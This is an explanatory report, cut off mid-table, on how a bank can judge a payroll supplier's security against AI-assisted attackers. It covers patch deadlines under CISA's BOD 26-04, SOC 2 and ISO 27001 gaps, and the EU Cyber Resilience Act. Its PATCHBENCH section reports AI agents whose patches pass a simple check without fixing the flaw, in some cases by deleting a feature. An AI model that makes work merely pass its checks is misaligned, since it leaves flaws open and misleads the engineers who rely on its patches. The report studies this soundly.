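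The backlog takes time to show up in the patching record. If the team works through fixes in order of arrival, about 100 fixes, or two weeks' work, are waiting ten days into the surge. A fix that arrives then will just miss the supplier's 14-day deadline, but nobody can record the miss until about day 24. Until then, the supplier can truthfully report that it has met every deadline. A fix that arrives at the end of the eighth week waits more than 11 weeks.

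A good patching record before the surge predicts little about how a team will keep up during it, because a team can't install more fixes than arrive. The four teams below would all have had the same perfect record before the surge.

| Fixes the team can install per week | Waiting after the eight-week surge | Weeks to clear at 45 arrivals a week |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 560 | 112 |
| 60 | 480 | 32 |
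| 80 | 320 | 9 |
| 120 | 0 | 0 |

Ten more fixes a week would save the first team 80 weeks. The bank would have to ask about this spare capacity, because ordinary patching reports don't include it.

The example treats all fixes as equally urgent, but sensible teams set priorities. Recent attacks on a flaw are a better guide to its urgency than how new it is. Verizon examined 991 KEV flaws that attackers had tried to exploit in the past year. Nearly half came under attack almost every day, and four-fifths of that group had CVE records from before 2024. The chance that attacks on a flaw will resume within the next month falls by about half after 30 days without any, by half again at 90 days and by half again at around nine months. Verizon warns that AI could change this pattern, which partly reflects how many exploits attackers have time to build and maintain.

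### CISA's Directive 26-04

CISA has made this kind of sorting compulsory for US federal civilian agencies. *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive issued on 10 June, says one reason for the change is that AI may further shorten the time between the release of a patch and attacks on the flaw it fixes. It replaces two older directives, one of which created the KEV catalogue. Agencies must start meeting the new deadlines from 7 December 2026.

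For each flaw on each machine, an agency answers four questions:

- Can strangers reach the machine over a public network?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets to running the exploit?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the vulnerable software, or only partial control? Access to all the information on the machine also counts as total.

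CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every CVE. According to the patching company Automox, each agency has to answer the first itself and must treat a machine as exposed unless it can prove otherwise.

The answers can combine in 16 ways. The deadlines below come from the directive's decision table, as reproduced in CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*.

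| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days + check | 3 days | 3 days + check |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + check |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |

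"Check" means that the agency must also look for signs that someone broke in before the patch.

Published summaries differ over the three-day tier. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* says that meeting three of the four criteria is enough, while Automox objects that counting criteria is the wrong method. The table partly supports both. Any three unfavourable answers lead to a three-day deadline, but with fewer than three, the deadline depends on which answers are unfavourable. A flaw with one unfavourable answer gets 14 days if it is the KEV listing, 60 days if it is exposure or automation, and no fixed deadline if it is total control.

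The table also sets a three-day deadline for some flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. The payroll upload flaw would be one of them, because strangers can reach the page, an attacker could automate the attack, and a successful attacker would control the server. An agency with that server would have to patch it within three days, even though the supplier's own rule allows 14.

Judgements about whether attackers can automate an exploit can go out of date as models improve. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's approval programme for cloud services, therefore tells providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't. When a flaw outside KEV gives total control of an exposed machine, this assumption cuts the deadline from 14 days to three.

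The check for earlier compromise exists because, in CISA's words, "applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor". An intruder who got in before the patch may have created an account that still works afterwards. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out the timetable CISA recommends, counted from the flaw's entry in KEV. The agency decides within two hours whether it needs the check. By hour 24, it saves whatever the machine would lose on shutdown, such as the contents of memory, then patches the machine and begins to contain any intrusion. It saves this data first because patching could destroy traces of the intruder. It analyses the evidence during the second day and writes a report by hour 72.

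### Two flaws, two deadlines

Compliance Hub (2026) describes two old flaws in the KEV catalogue that show how the table works. CVE-2019-1068 lets an attacker run code on Microsoft's SQL Server database software. CVE-2015-3246, in a Linux component called libuser, is useful only to someone who already has access to the machine.

For an internet-facing SQL Server, all four answers are unfavourable, so the agency must patch it within three days and check for intruders. The table sets the same requirements if the server is taken off the internet, because the flaw is still in KEV, can be exploited automatically and gives an attacker total control. An intruder who has reached any nearby machine could use the flaw to spread through the network.

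Compliance Hub gives the libuser flaw two weeks, since an attacker can't automate an attack that first needs another way in. The two-week deadline applies only if the machine is unexposed or the flaw gives partial control. A similar flaw that gave total control of a public web server would fall into the three-day tier, because the exposure question is about whether the machine is exposed, not whether strangers can reach the flaw itself. The shorter deadline may be justified, because an attacker could use one flaw to enter the web server and the next to take it over.

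A rule based on severity score alone might have put both in the same queue. At one agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws needed a patch within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next major upgrade, according to The Record. If the same shares applied to the supplier's surge, at most 48 of the 120 weekly fixes would have a deadline, and the team can install 50. There would still be a backlog of 560, but all of those fixes could wait. The supplier's mix of flaws may be worse than that agency's.

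### Objections to the deadlines

Many security teams doubt that anyone can patch in three days. An alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that companies may treat them as a schedule for everyone. Verizon found that 60–70% of KEV cases were still open after seven days, regardless of the year or the organisation's maturity, and suggested that this might be close to the limit for any process that relies on people. runZero's *Beyond bugs* (2026), by Tod Beardsley, a former section chief at CISA, concludes that large companies can't realistically fix every KEV flaw on a human timescale.

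CISA's Chris Butera replied that officials had rejected a 24-hour deadline and chosen three days because it was fast and agencies could meet it, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). Agencies also had 180 days to prepare. Verizon's figure is weaker evidence against CISA than it looks, because it covers every KEV flaw on every machine, including many that teams had good reason to leave for later, and doesn't measure how fast they could fix the few most dangerous ones. CISA's claim that agencies can meet the deadline is also untested, since the deadlines have not yet taken effect. Cybersecurity Dive notes that many agencies have small security teams and incomplete inventories, and that CISA will review the deadlines every year to decide whether to shorten them.

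A hurried patch can also break the system it protects. In an invented example, ten more days of testing would cut the chance of a payroll outage from 3% to 1%. If an outage costs $50,000, the testing saves $1,000 on average. If the server faces the internet and has a 1% chance of a break-in during those ten days, at a cost of $2 million, the delay costs $20,000 on average. On an internal machine with a 0.01% chance, the delay costs only $200, so the testing is worthwhile. One deadline for every machine therefore makes little sense. The supplier can also patch a few machines first, watch them for a day and then patch the rest, all within three days.

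Updates can also carry malicious code. Verizon describes the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders put a back door into a company's software and its customers installed it. In August 2026, Assured reported that a worm called ChainDrop was spreading through the software supply chain. Automatic updating would install a malicious release everywhere at once. Waiting a few days gives others time to notice the problem, so a short delay makes sense for routine new versions, but much less sense for a fix to a flaw that attackers are already using on an exposed server.

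Some systems have no patch. The maker may need more than three days to write one or may no longer support the product. The Wiley Rein alert criticises CISA's guidance for not addressing this, and Cybersecurity Dive expects that some agencies would have to disconnect important systems until a patch arrived. FedRAMP lets cloud providers use other protections that keep attackers from reaching the flaw, and a system with no prospect of a patch has to rely on these protections permanently.

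Patching, however fast, cannot prevent the first use of a zero-day. In the exposure table, even a patch installed on the day of its release leaves a seven-day window if the exploit was ready a week earlier. But more attackers usually follow the first. According to Help Net Security's account of Google's findings, at least two groups exploited a set of flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patch in 2025, and three more did so afterwards. Prompt patching could have stopped the later three if the earlier groups had not already left a way back in.

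Patching also blocks only some of the ways attackers get in. Exploited flaws became the most common starting point for breaches in Verizon's data, rising from 20% to 31% in a year. Beardsley points out that the remaining 69% began another way, such as with a stolen password or a deceptive phone call.

### Can AI write the patches?

If AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them, one remedy is to have AI write the repairs. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI agents on repairing 213 flaws from 32 open-source C and C++ projects. Each agent received the source code, an input that made the program fail, and the tools to rebuild and run it.

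Earlier tests of such agents usually checked only whether the original input still caused a failure. On one of those benchmarks, the best agent passed 97.3% of the tasks. But about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled those that human developers had already published, which suggests that the models had seen the answers in training. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the code around them. They also chose flaws whose cause lay away from where the program failed, so their tasks are probably harder than average.

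They then tried each patch on related inputs that triggered the same flaw, and checked that the program still behaved correctly on ordinary ones.

| Agent and model | Stops the original input | Stops related inputs too | Keeps normal behaviour | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
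| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

A software maker that relied on the simple check would therefore accept 207 of the best agent's patches, of which 81, or 39%, were wrong. About half of those 81 added a check near the point of failure without correcting the cause. The equivalent in the payroll program would be to reject the tester's file but still run a slightly different one. Other patches removed the danger by removing a feature. One agent fixed a program that analyses network traffic by deleting the block that read details of encrypted connections.

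Raising the best agent's budget from $5 to $15 per task increased its success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%, and raising it to $25 brought no further gain. All 11 agents failed the same 67 tasks. The best agent's real success rate is slightly lower than these figures, because a manual review found that 7.1% of its accepted patches left part of the flaw in place. Stronger models have appeared since these tests and may well do better. But Shen and colleagues judged each patch against a correct one they had prepared, and a maker facing a new flaw has no correct patch to compare against.

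A partial fix can be worse than it looks because it alerts attackers to the flaw, and they can then look for the route the patch missed. For now, AI can draft patches, but an engineer who understands the program should review them before release.

Better draft patches would mainly help software makers, who took 52 days on average to fix flaws in 2021, according to figures that Shen and colleagues cite. Organisations that run the software lack the people and suitable hours to test and install patches that already exist, and makers who write patches faster will send them more. Automatic installation helps these organisations more directly. NHS Digital reports that since May 2026 Microsoft has turned on hot patching by default for eligible Windows devices under its management service. Hot patches take effect without waiting for a restart.

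### Patching measures worth reporting

Suppose the payroll supplier has 100 servers exposed to the internet, all with the same flaw. It patches 90 on day 2 and the other ten on day 60. The mean time to patch is 7.8 days and the median is 2, and both would look good in a report to the bank. But an attacker scanning for the flaw needs to find only one of the ten servers left unpatched for two months.

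The average can even improve when a supplier leaves systems unpatched, because many patching reports calculate it only from completed repairs. If the supplier never patched the last ten servers, they would drop out of the calculation and the average would fall to 2 days. The supplier should instead report how long the slowest tenth of its exposed systems took to patch, and count every machine still unpatched by how long it has waited so far.

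A few other figures would fill in what an average hides:

| Measure | What the supplier reports |
|---|---|
| Exposure window | Days each exposed machine ran unpatched after the first public sign of a working exploit |
| Deadlines met | The share for each tier separately, so that easy fixes can't make up for missed urgent ones |
| Backlog | Fixes waiting, and the age of the oldest in each tier |
| Spare capacity | The most fixes the team has installed in a week, next to the usual number arriving |
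| Checks for compromise | The share of required checks that the team finished, and what they found |
| Unknown machines | Machines whose software version or exposure the supplier can't establish |

The measured exposure window is always a minimum, because attackers don't announce their private exploits. Vendors have begun to suggest similar lists of metrics. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* proposes replacing the mean time to repair with the share of deadlines met, and also tracking the number of exposed machines. Tenable, which sells tools for this work, calculates that taking a machine off the public internet moves 76.7% of its flaws to a longer deadline.

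Spare capacity is the hardest of these to judge from past records, since a quiet year doesn't test it. The supplier could measure it with a drill on an ordinary working day, treating a harmless update as an emergency patch due within three days and recording when the last exposed server received it.

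## What does a supplier's assurance report leave out, and what should it cover?

The payroll supplier could measure its spare patching capacity with a drill, but the bank would probably never see the result. Suppliers usually send customers something more general, such as a SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate or a completed questionnaire. Any of these can be accurate and still show little about whether an attacker with AI would get in.

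### How a supplier gets a SOC 2 report

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC 2 reports. The supplier first describes its system: the payroll website, the servers behind it, the people who run them and the controls that protect them. Its managers sign a statement that the description is fair and the controls are adequate. An independent accountant then examines the evidence and gives an opinion. A Type 2 report also describes the accountant's tests and their results, according to the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022).

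The auditor judges the controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls provide reasonable assurance that the supplier kept its own commitments to customers. If the supplier has promised a penetration test every year, one test a year is enough. The criteria include no standard for how strong an attacker the controls have to stop.

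A Type 2 report typically covers six or twelve months, and the auditor tests samples from that period. Sampling usually reveals widespread failures but often misses rare ones. Suppose the auditor picks 25 patches at random from a long list. If the supplier installed 5% of the patches on the list late, the auditor has a 28% chance of missing every late one (0.95²⁵). If only 1% were late, the chance is 78%. A server missing from the supplier's inventory can't appear in the sample.

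The supplier also has a lot of influence over the result, because it decides which systems the report covers and which auditor to hire. Auditors who work quickly and keep clients happy win repeat business. Suppliers could also choose the controls under SAS 70, the report SOC 2 replaced, which accountants had designed for controls that affect financial statements. Zeltser's *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* credits SOC 2 with fixing that by adding set criteria.

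The other two documents have different weaknesses:

| | SOC 2 Type 2 report | ISO 27001 certificate | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses what it covers | The supplier | The supplier, within the standard's rules | The customer |
| Who checks it | An accountant whom the supplier hires | A certification body that the supplier hires | Often nobody |
| What the customer sees | A description of the system, the tests and the results | Usually a page or two with the scope and dates | The supplier's answers |
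| What it is best for | Whether particular controls ran during a past period | Whether the supplier manages security risks in an organised way | Questions that no standard document covers |

The most important line on an ISO 27001 certificate is the one that states its scope. A certificate for "software development at head office" may not cover the servers that hold the bank's salary data. The bank should also ask for the Statement of Applicability, a longer document in which the supplier lists the controls it uses and justifies leaving out others from the standard's list. This document won't contain test results either.

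A bank can use a questionnaire to ask a supplier directly about attackers who use AI. The bank learns more if it asks for a number or a document than if it asks a yes-or-no question, because a supplier that buys two days of testing a year can truthfully answer yes to "Do you carry out regular penetration tests?"

### One control, read closely

EY says wording such as "annual penetration testing is performed with findings remediated" may no longer satisfy customers. Suppose the payroll supplier's Type 2 report for 2025 includes this control, and the auditor found no exceptions.

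The auditor would get the penetration test report, confirm that its date falls within the audit period and check that the supplier dealt with the findings. Pentest-Tools.com, which sells scanning software, advises suppliers in *Automated vulnerability evidence for SOC 2 compliance* to keep proof that they fixed and retested each flaw. This evidence is useful because it shows that the test happened and that somebody acted on it.

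The auditor doesn't judge whether the testers tried hard enough, so a two-day test would satisfy the control as well as a forty-day one. So would a test by any of the ten professionals whom Lin and colleagues paid to attack a university network, including those who found only a few of the 49 known flaws. The control also sets no minimum scope, so the supplier could test the payroll website every year and never test its connection into the bank.

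"Remediated" has no deadline either. If the testers found the upload flaw in February and the supplier fixed it in November, the control still passes, even though the flaw was open for nine months. Some suppliers also count a finding as dealt with when a manager has accepted the risk. The report usually doesn't list the findings, and without them the bank can't tell which of these happened.

The examination may not cover the whole service, because the AICPA's rules let a supplier leave out a subcontractor's controls. Accountants call this the carve-out method. If the payroll supplier carves out the company that hosts its servers, the bank needs that company's report as well. That report may cover different months and carve out further companies.

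The report is also old by the time the bank relies on it. If the testers worked in February 2025 and the accountant signed in March 2026, this could still be the supplier's latest report in December 2026, 22 months after the test. The test took place 14 months before any AI model finished AISI's simulated corporate network. The supplier may have tested again since, but those results will appear in the next report. The supplier's managers often cover the gap with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed. No auditor checks the letter, and it covers changes at the supplier but not among attackers.

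### "Fast and easy" reports

All this assumes that the auditor did the work properly. *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, a February 2026 article in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, raised doubts about that. It says dozens of technology companies now sell tools for preparing SOC 2 reports, and some promise results within weeks or even hours. Most of these companies aren't accountants and can't sign the reports, so they send customers to accounting firms in their networks. Some of their marketing alludes to thousands of reports a year.

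The tools can collect evidence directly from a supplier's systems, which is quicker and probably more reliable than dozens of screenshots. But the accountants the magazine interviewed worried about pressure to cut corners. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said any five reports from one of these firms could be identical apart from the client's logo. A rushed auditor may also rely too heavily on inquiry, which means asking the supplier whether a control works and accepting the answer.

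In March, IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) described an anonymous whistleblower's more serious allegation that Delve, a company that automates this paperwork, had fabricated SOC 2 and ISO 27001 evidence and sent customers to auditors who approved it without proper checks. Delve denies this, saying that it doesn't issue the reports, that independent auditors are responsible for their opinions and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. Even if the allegations are true, they don't show how common such reports are. Mondaq's legal commentary *The Delve Scandal* says they are probably not the norm. The checks it suggests include asking who performed the audit and looking further when a report shows no incidents across dozens of organisations.

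The AICPA responded through peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm check its work. Reviewers had often looked at a single SOC 2 engagement, so they couldn't tell whether a firm reused the same report. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the guidance they received from the institute in May. If reviewers see timelines that look unreasonable or other warning signs, they may select several engagements, often about five, from different partners. They compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's, looking for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. A firm that fails may have to change its quality system or have an outsider review its completed work.

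From 1 June the AICPA also planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews early and help them choose engagements. Under its enhanced oversight programme, which dates from the mid-2010s, specialists check some of the peer reviewers' conclusions. The AICPA's members compete with the cheap providers, so they have a commercial reason to complain about them. Comparing five reports is still a sensible test and would catch O'Brien's example.

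Better peer review should make reports more honest, but it doesn't change what they cover. A conscientious auditor can still confirm that a supplier held its annual two-day test, and the criteria have not changed since 2022 to require more. The AICPA still publishes its *2017 Trust Services Criteria (With Revised Points of Focus)* (2023). The 2022 revision changed only the "points of focus", which the accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023) describes as considerations that could apply to a supplier's controls, not as criteria. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) lists points on testing and installing patches and on threats to data recovery among the additions.

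Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026) reports that draft standards would make auditors pay closer attention to risks and to how reliable their evidence is. The standards would apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029, and as of late August the AICPA had not approved them. In October the AICPA also launched a certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) describes it as a review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The certification addresses a company's own AI, so it wouldn't help the bank judge a payroll supplier's defences against someone else's AI.

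A supplier can describe stronger controls in a SOC 2 report without waiting for new criteria. Zhang explains in *Hacktron Is SOC 2 Type 1 Compliant* that Hacktron, a security company, had its auditor include quarterly scans by the company's own AI agents in its report. Hacktron sells those agents and the report is only Type 1, so it doesn't establish that they worked.

### What EY and APRA want added

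EY expects customers and auditors to look harder at five areas:

| Area | What EY wants a supplier to show |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability management | It finds flaws with several tools and ranks them by exposure and likely exploitation as well as severity |
| Patching | It meets its deadlines on every system, including old and acquired ones, and is moving from weeks to days for critical flaws |
| Secure development | It keeps evidence of its threat modelling, and links the results of code scans to controls and repair times |
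| Vendor risk | It examines software suppliers as closely as it examines major suppliers such as cloud hosts |
| Penetration testing | It combines continuous automated tests, periodic deep tests by people, red-team exercises, and tests of new or changed systems before launch |

EY sells SOC reports, and a longer list of controls means more work for firms like it. EY gives no evidence that suppliers who follow the list suffer fewer break-ins. Still, the list addresses several gaps in the annual-test control, particularly patching speed and depth of testing. The main omission from its five areas is how long the supplier would need to restore the payroll after a successful attack, which the bank's staff would probably care about most.

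APRA's letter of April 2026 reported limited evidence that contracts with AI suppliers gave firms audit rights or required notice of incidents. The regulator expects firms to map their "fourth parties", the companies on which their suppliers depend, and to obtain enough information to check the service. APRA was writing about AI suppliers, but the same gaps matter with a payroll company. With an audit right, the bank could examine the connection that the penetration testers skipped, and a map of fourth parties would include the hosting company that the SOC 2 report leaves out.

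### The assumptions behind the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and hardware products sold in the EU. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, and most of the rest will apply from 11 December 2027. A maker checks its product against the requirements, or has someone else do so, and then adds the CE marking to declare that the product conforms. The payroll software's maker would have to do this if it sells in the EU.

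*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, July 2026) argues that AI has undermined the EU's Cyber Resilience Act before its main duties begin. The European Commission proposed the law in September 2022, about two and a half months before ChatGPT appeared. It requires makers to follow a process of assessing risks, handling the flaws they learn about and issuing updates, but it doesn't require products to be free of flaws. The paper identifies four unstated assumptions on which that process depends.

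| Assumption | What AI changes, according to the paper | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws takes scarce, skilled people | Makers face many more findings but can still deal with the most dangerous first | Strained |
| A maker can know a product's exploitable flaws when it goes on sale | Someone can cheaply find another flaw a week later in the same, unchanged product | Broken |
| Exploitation is rare and detectable | Automated attacks become constant or leave fewer traces | Broken |
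| Repairs keep pace with discovery | Attackers have an exploit before customers can install the update | Broken |

Mayoral-Vilches calls an assumption "strained" when new guidance could fix the problem, because the law already lets makers set priorities according to risk. An assumption is "broken" when a maker could follow the process perfectly and its certificate would still be misleading. The paper's example is an internet camera that passes every check and then becomes easy to attack because a new tool appears. The paper rates nine provisions, two as strained, five as broken and two as somewhere in between.

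The law supports some of this. Prighter's *Annex I Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* reproduces the requirement that a product go on sale "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", subject to the maker's risk assessment. A substantial modification can require a new assessment, but the European Union defines such a modification as a change to the product. A better attack tool doesn't change the camera, so it doesn't trigger a new assessment.

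But after the sale, the maker must still handle flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and keep its risk assessment up to date. If it has reason to believe that the product no longer conforms, it must correct the problem immediately, or withdraw or recall the product. The law defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use "under practical operational conditions". A known flaw that was impractical to exploit in 2025 might therefore become exploitable in the legal sense when a new model makes the attack practical. So Mayoral-Vilches's claim that the law has no variable for the adversary seems too strong.

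The paper's argument is stronger for flaws that nobody has reported, since a maker can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about. The paper is also right that the CE marking gives buyers no information about how attackers have changed since the check.

Its argument about detecting exploitation is more mixed. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware that someone is exploiting a flaw, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure. The law requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in someone's system, so failed probes don't count. This weakens the paper's prediction that constant automated probing will make the reporting trigger meaningless. Exploitation that leaves no trace is a bigger problem, because the maker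 would have nothing to report.

Too many real cases could also overwhelm the process. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that the reporting platform opened without an interface for automatic submissions, so makers have to enter each notification through the website.

In *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024), Ruohonen and Timmers compare the law's "actively exploited" trigger with the American idea of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV). One practical difference for the payroll supplier is that CISA publishes its KEV catalogue, whereas EU notifications go to national response teams and ENISA. The maker must also inform affected users, but the law sets no deadline in hours for doing so. A supplier that wants to be told within a day has to include that deadline in its contract with the maker.

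For the assumption about repairs, Mayoral-Vilches uses data on 3,549 exploited flaws. The median time from disclosure to the first known exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. Because it is a median, this figure is better evidence than Google's average. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that the data leaves out flaws nobody exploited, and that most of the fall came before AI agents were in use. In the latest figures, 58% of the exploits existed within 24 hours of disclosure. A quick update could have arrived before the other 42%, and even a late update protects customers whom attackers haven't reached yet. Mayoral-Vilches therefore goes further than the data in calling the race between updates and exploits "unwinnable".

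The proposed remedy is continuous defence by AI agents, with the certificate showing that a product has it. Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics, sells a product of this kind for robots. In its own tests, an AI attacker achieved 79% of its objectives against an undefended humanoid robot and 14% against a defended one. For a robotic lawn mower, the figure fell from 75% to 8%. But the product also includes a firewall and other conventional protections. The tests compared the whole package with undefended robots, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the AI.

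The paper also proposes that makers have their products assessed against a stated level of attacker capability, which regulators would update regularly. The bank can ask its payroll supplier for the same kind of assessment now, without any new product.

### An evidence request for the payroll supplier

The request below is for facts that the SOC 2 report leaves out. The answers are invented examples of what a reasonably well-run supplier might say in December 2026.

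| What the bank asks for | The supplier's answer | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker budget tested | Ten tester-days and $500 of AI model use, in September | The model spending is a twentieth of the $10,000 that the bank expects attackers to have from April 2027 |
| Scope and exclusions | Payroll website and server; not the connection into the bank, the help desk or the hosting company | Nobody tested the route that could do the bank most harm |
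| Slowest patching times | The slowest tenth of exposed servers took up to 60 days | The 14-day rule has exceptions that an average would hide |
| Use of AI code review | The supplier's own code, at every release; three serious findings still open. The software's maker has not answered | The supplier is looking for its own mistakes but doesn't know whether the maker is |
| Component inventory | A list of all programs and libraries with versions, updated monthly | The supplier may need up to a month to learn that it is running a newly announced flaw |
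| Containment test | Testers started with control of the payroll server and reached two other machines, but not the bank | A break-in through the upload page would spread, though perhaps not as far as the bank |
| Recovery test | Staff restored the payroll from backup in 19 hours | The bank can pay salaries on time if an attack comes at least a day before payday |
| Notification time | 72 hours after confirming an incident | The bank could hear too late to close the connection |
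| Evidence expiry date | 31 March 2027, or earlier after a major change | The bank must ask for a new test before attackers' expected budget rises |

Part of the value of these answers is that they are mixed, whereas a questionnaire would probably have recorded a yes for penetration testing, patching, backups and incident notification.

The notification time is the point most worth arguing over. An unopposed attacker who matched GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours could finish more than two days before the supplier had to call the bank. The notification period also starts only when the supplier confirms an incident, which may take a week of investigation. The bank should ask for a call within a few hours of a serious suspicion. It will get some false alarms, but temporarily closing the connection causes little disruption on most days of the month.

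The number of findings from an AI code review can mislead. A supplier that reports three open flaws may be safer than one that reports none because it never looked. The bank should ask which model the supplier used, how much of the code the review covered and who checked the results. For software that the supplier buys rather than writes, the maker has to answer these questions. The component inventory, which the Cyber Resilience Act calls a software bill of materials, shows which makers to ask.

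The bank shouldn't give every item the same expiry date. The penetration test expires when the bank expects attackers to have a bigger budget. The component inventory goes out of date with the next software release, and the recovery result remains useful until the supplier changes its backups or its data grows substantially.

Most of the answers still come from the supplier. The bank could ask the testing firm to confirm the budget and scope in a short letter, and the supplier could add the patching and notification targets to its SOC 2 controls so that the auditor tests them next year. Neither step would guarantee good tests, but an outsider would have checked the basic facts.

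### Cost, secrecy and bargaining power

Small suppliers already spend a lot of time on assurance. If the payroll company has 30 customers that each send 200 questions a year, and each answer takes five minutes, it spends 500 hours a year answering them. Adding nine demanding items to every questionnaire would increase that time. If all 30 customers instead accepted the same evidence pack, and the pack took 60 hours to prepare, the supplier would save 440 hours. It could use some of that time for the containment and recovery tests, which cost money under either approach.

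The bank can also ask fewer questions of lower-risk suppliers. A supplier that holds no sensitive data and has no connection to the bank's systems might need to answer only the questions about recovery and notification. A supplier with administrator access should answer every question, even if its contract is small.

Detailed answers can also help attackers. A report naming the ten servers that went unpatched for 60 days would be valuable to an attacker, and every customer would have a copy. If each of the 30 customers had a 2% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 45% (1 − 0.98³⁰). SOC 2 rules already restrict who may use a report, but they don't stop an intruder in a customer's network from reading it.

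The bank rarely needs to know which servers are waiting for patches. It can ask how many there are, how long they have waited and whether they face the internet. The need to keep information from attackers does not fully explain a supplier's refusal to give even these totals. The supplier can show more sensitive material, such as the full penetration test report, on a screen without handing over a copy. It can also withhold details of a flaw until it has fixed it, provided it discloses that the flaw exists and when it will be repaired.

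A customer's bargaining power limits what it can get from a supplier. A payroll company with 30 customers will probably listen to a bank, but a cloud provider with a million customers may offer only its standard SOC 2 report. APRA examined some of the largest financial firms in Australia and still found limited evidence of audit and notification clauses in their AI contracts. A smaller firm is unlikely to do better alone. It can limit what the provider's software can access, keep its own backups or choose another provider, but sometimes all the alternatives offer the same terms.

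Legal duties help customers who can't negotiate their contracts. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must tell affected users about an exploited flaw even if their contracts don't require it. APRA also wrote in its letter that it plans to engage with AI suppliers as part of its supervision, and it could get answers that a single bank would not.

### Providers that everyone shares

Concentration risk is the danger that many organisations will fail together because they depend on the same provider. APRA found that some firms depended heavily on one provider for several uses of AI, and that few had tested a plan for replacing a critical provider. It expects firms to consider systemic failures as well as their own.

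Suppliers can each pass a recovery test and still be unable to all recover at once. Suppose 30 payroll companies use the same hosting company, and each has shown that it can move to the same backup host within a week. If the backup host can take on only five new customers a week, the last companies to move will wait until the sixth week after the main host fails. A bank that uses one of these payroll companies could not discover this from that company's report, because it would also need to know the other 29 companies' plans.

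One answer to several of these problems is pooled assurance, in which a provider's customers jointly hire testers, agree the scope and share the results. A single SOC 2 examination can also serve many customers, but the supplier, rather than its customers, commissions it and decides what it covers.

Customers who act together can also afford a deeper test. At $60 an hour, a hundred tester-days cost $48,000. Few customers would pay that alone, but 30 of them could share it for $1,600 each, a third of the price of an ordinary ten-day test. The provider would find it harder to refuse 30 customers than one, and it would deal with one team of testers instead of 30. The testers could keep the sensitive details confidential and give each customer a summary.

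Pools also have weaknesses. If only ten customers join, each pays $4,800, as much as for an ordinary test, while the other 20 benefit from the repairs without paying. Everyone also relies on the same testers, so the whole group will be unaware of any flaw they miss. Some customers may therefore want to keep a small test of their own connection to the provider.

A pool of one payroll company's customers would still not notice that 30 payroll companies were relying on the same backup host. To detect this, the hosting company's customers would have to form their own pool, or a regulator would have to collect the contingency plans and add up the backup capacity they require.

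## Which basic security measures still hold when the flaw is unknown?

Even a test paid for by many customers may miss the upload flaw, and nobody can patch a flaw they don't know about. Suppose an attacker finds it first and takes control of the payroll server. To profit, the attacker still has to find other machines, reach the salary file or the connection to the bank, and finish before anyone intervenes. Several ordinary security measures make those steps harder, however the attacker got in. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* also argues that, while people keep discovering new vulnerabilities, effective controls remain the best line of defence.

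### What each measure does to an intrusion

| Measure | Stage it blocks or slows | In the payroll example | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing systems from the internet | Reconnaissance and entry | Only customers who sign in through a gateway can reach the upload page | The gateway is software too and may have its own flaw |
| Phishing-resistant login | Entry with a stolen password, and later logins to other machines | A password left on the payroll server doesn't open an administrator's account | The upload flaw needs no login |
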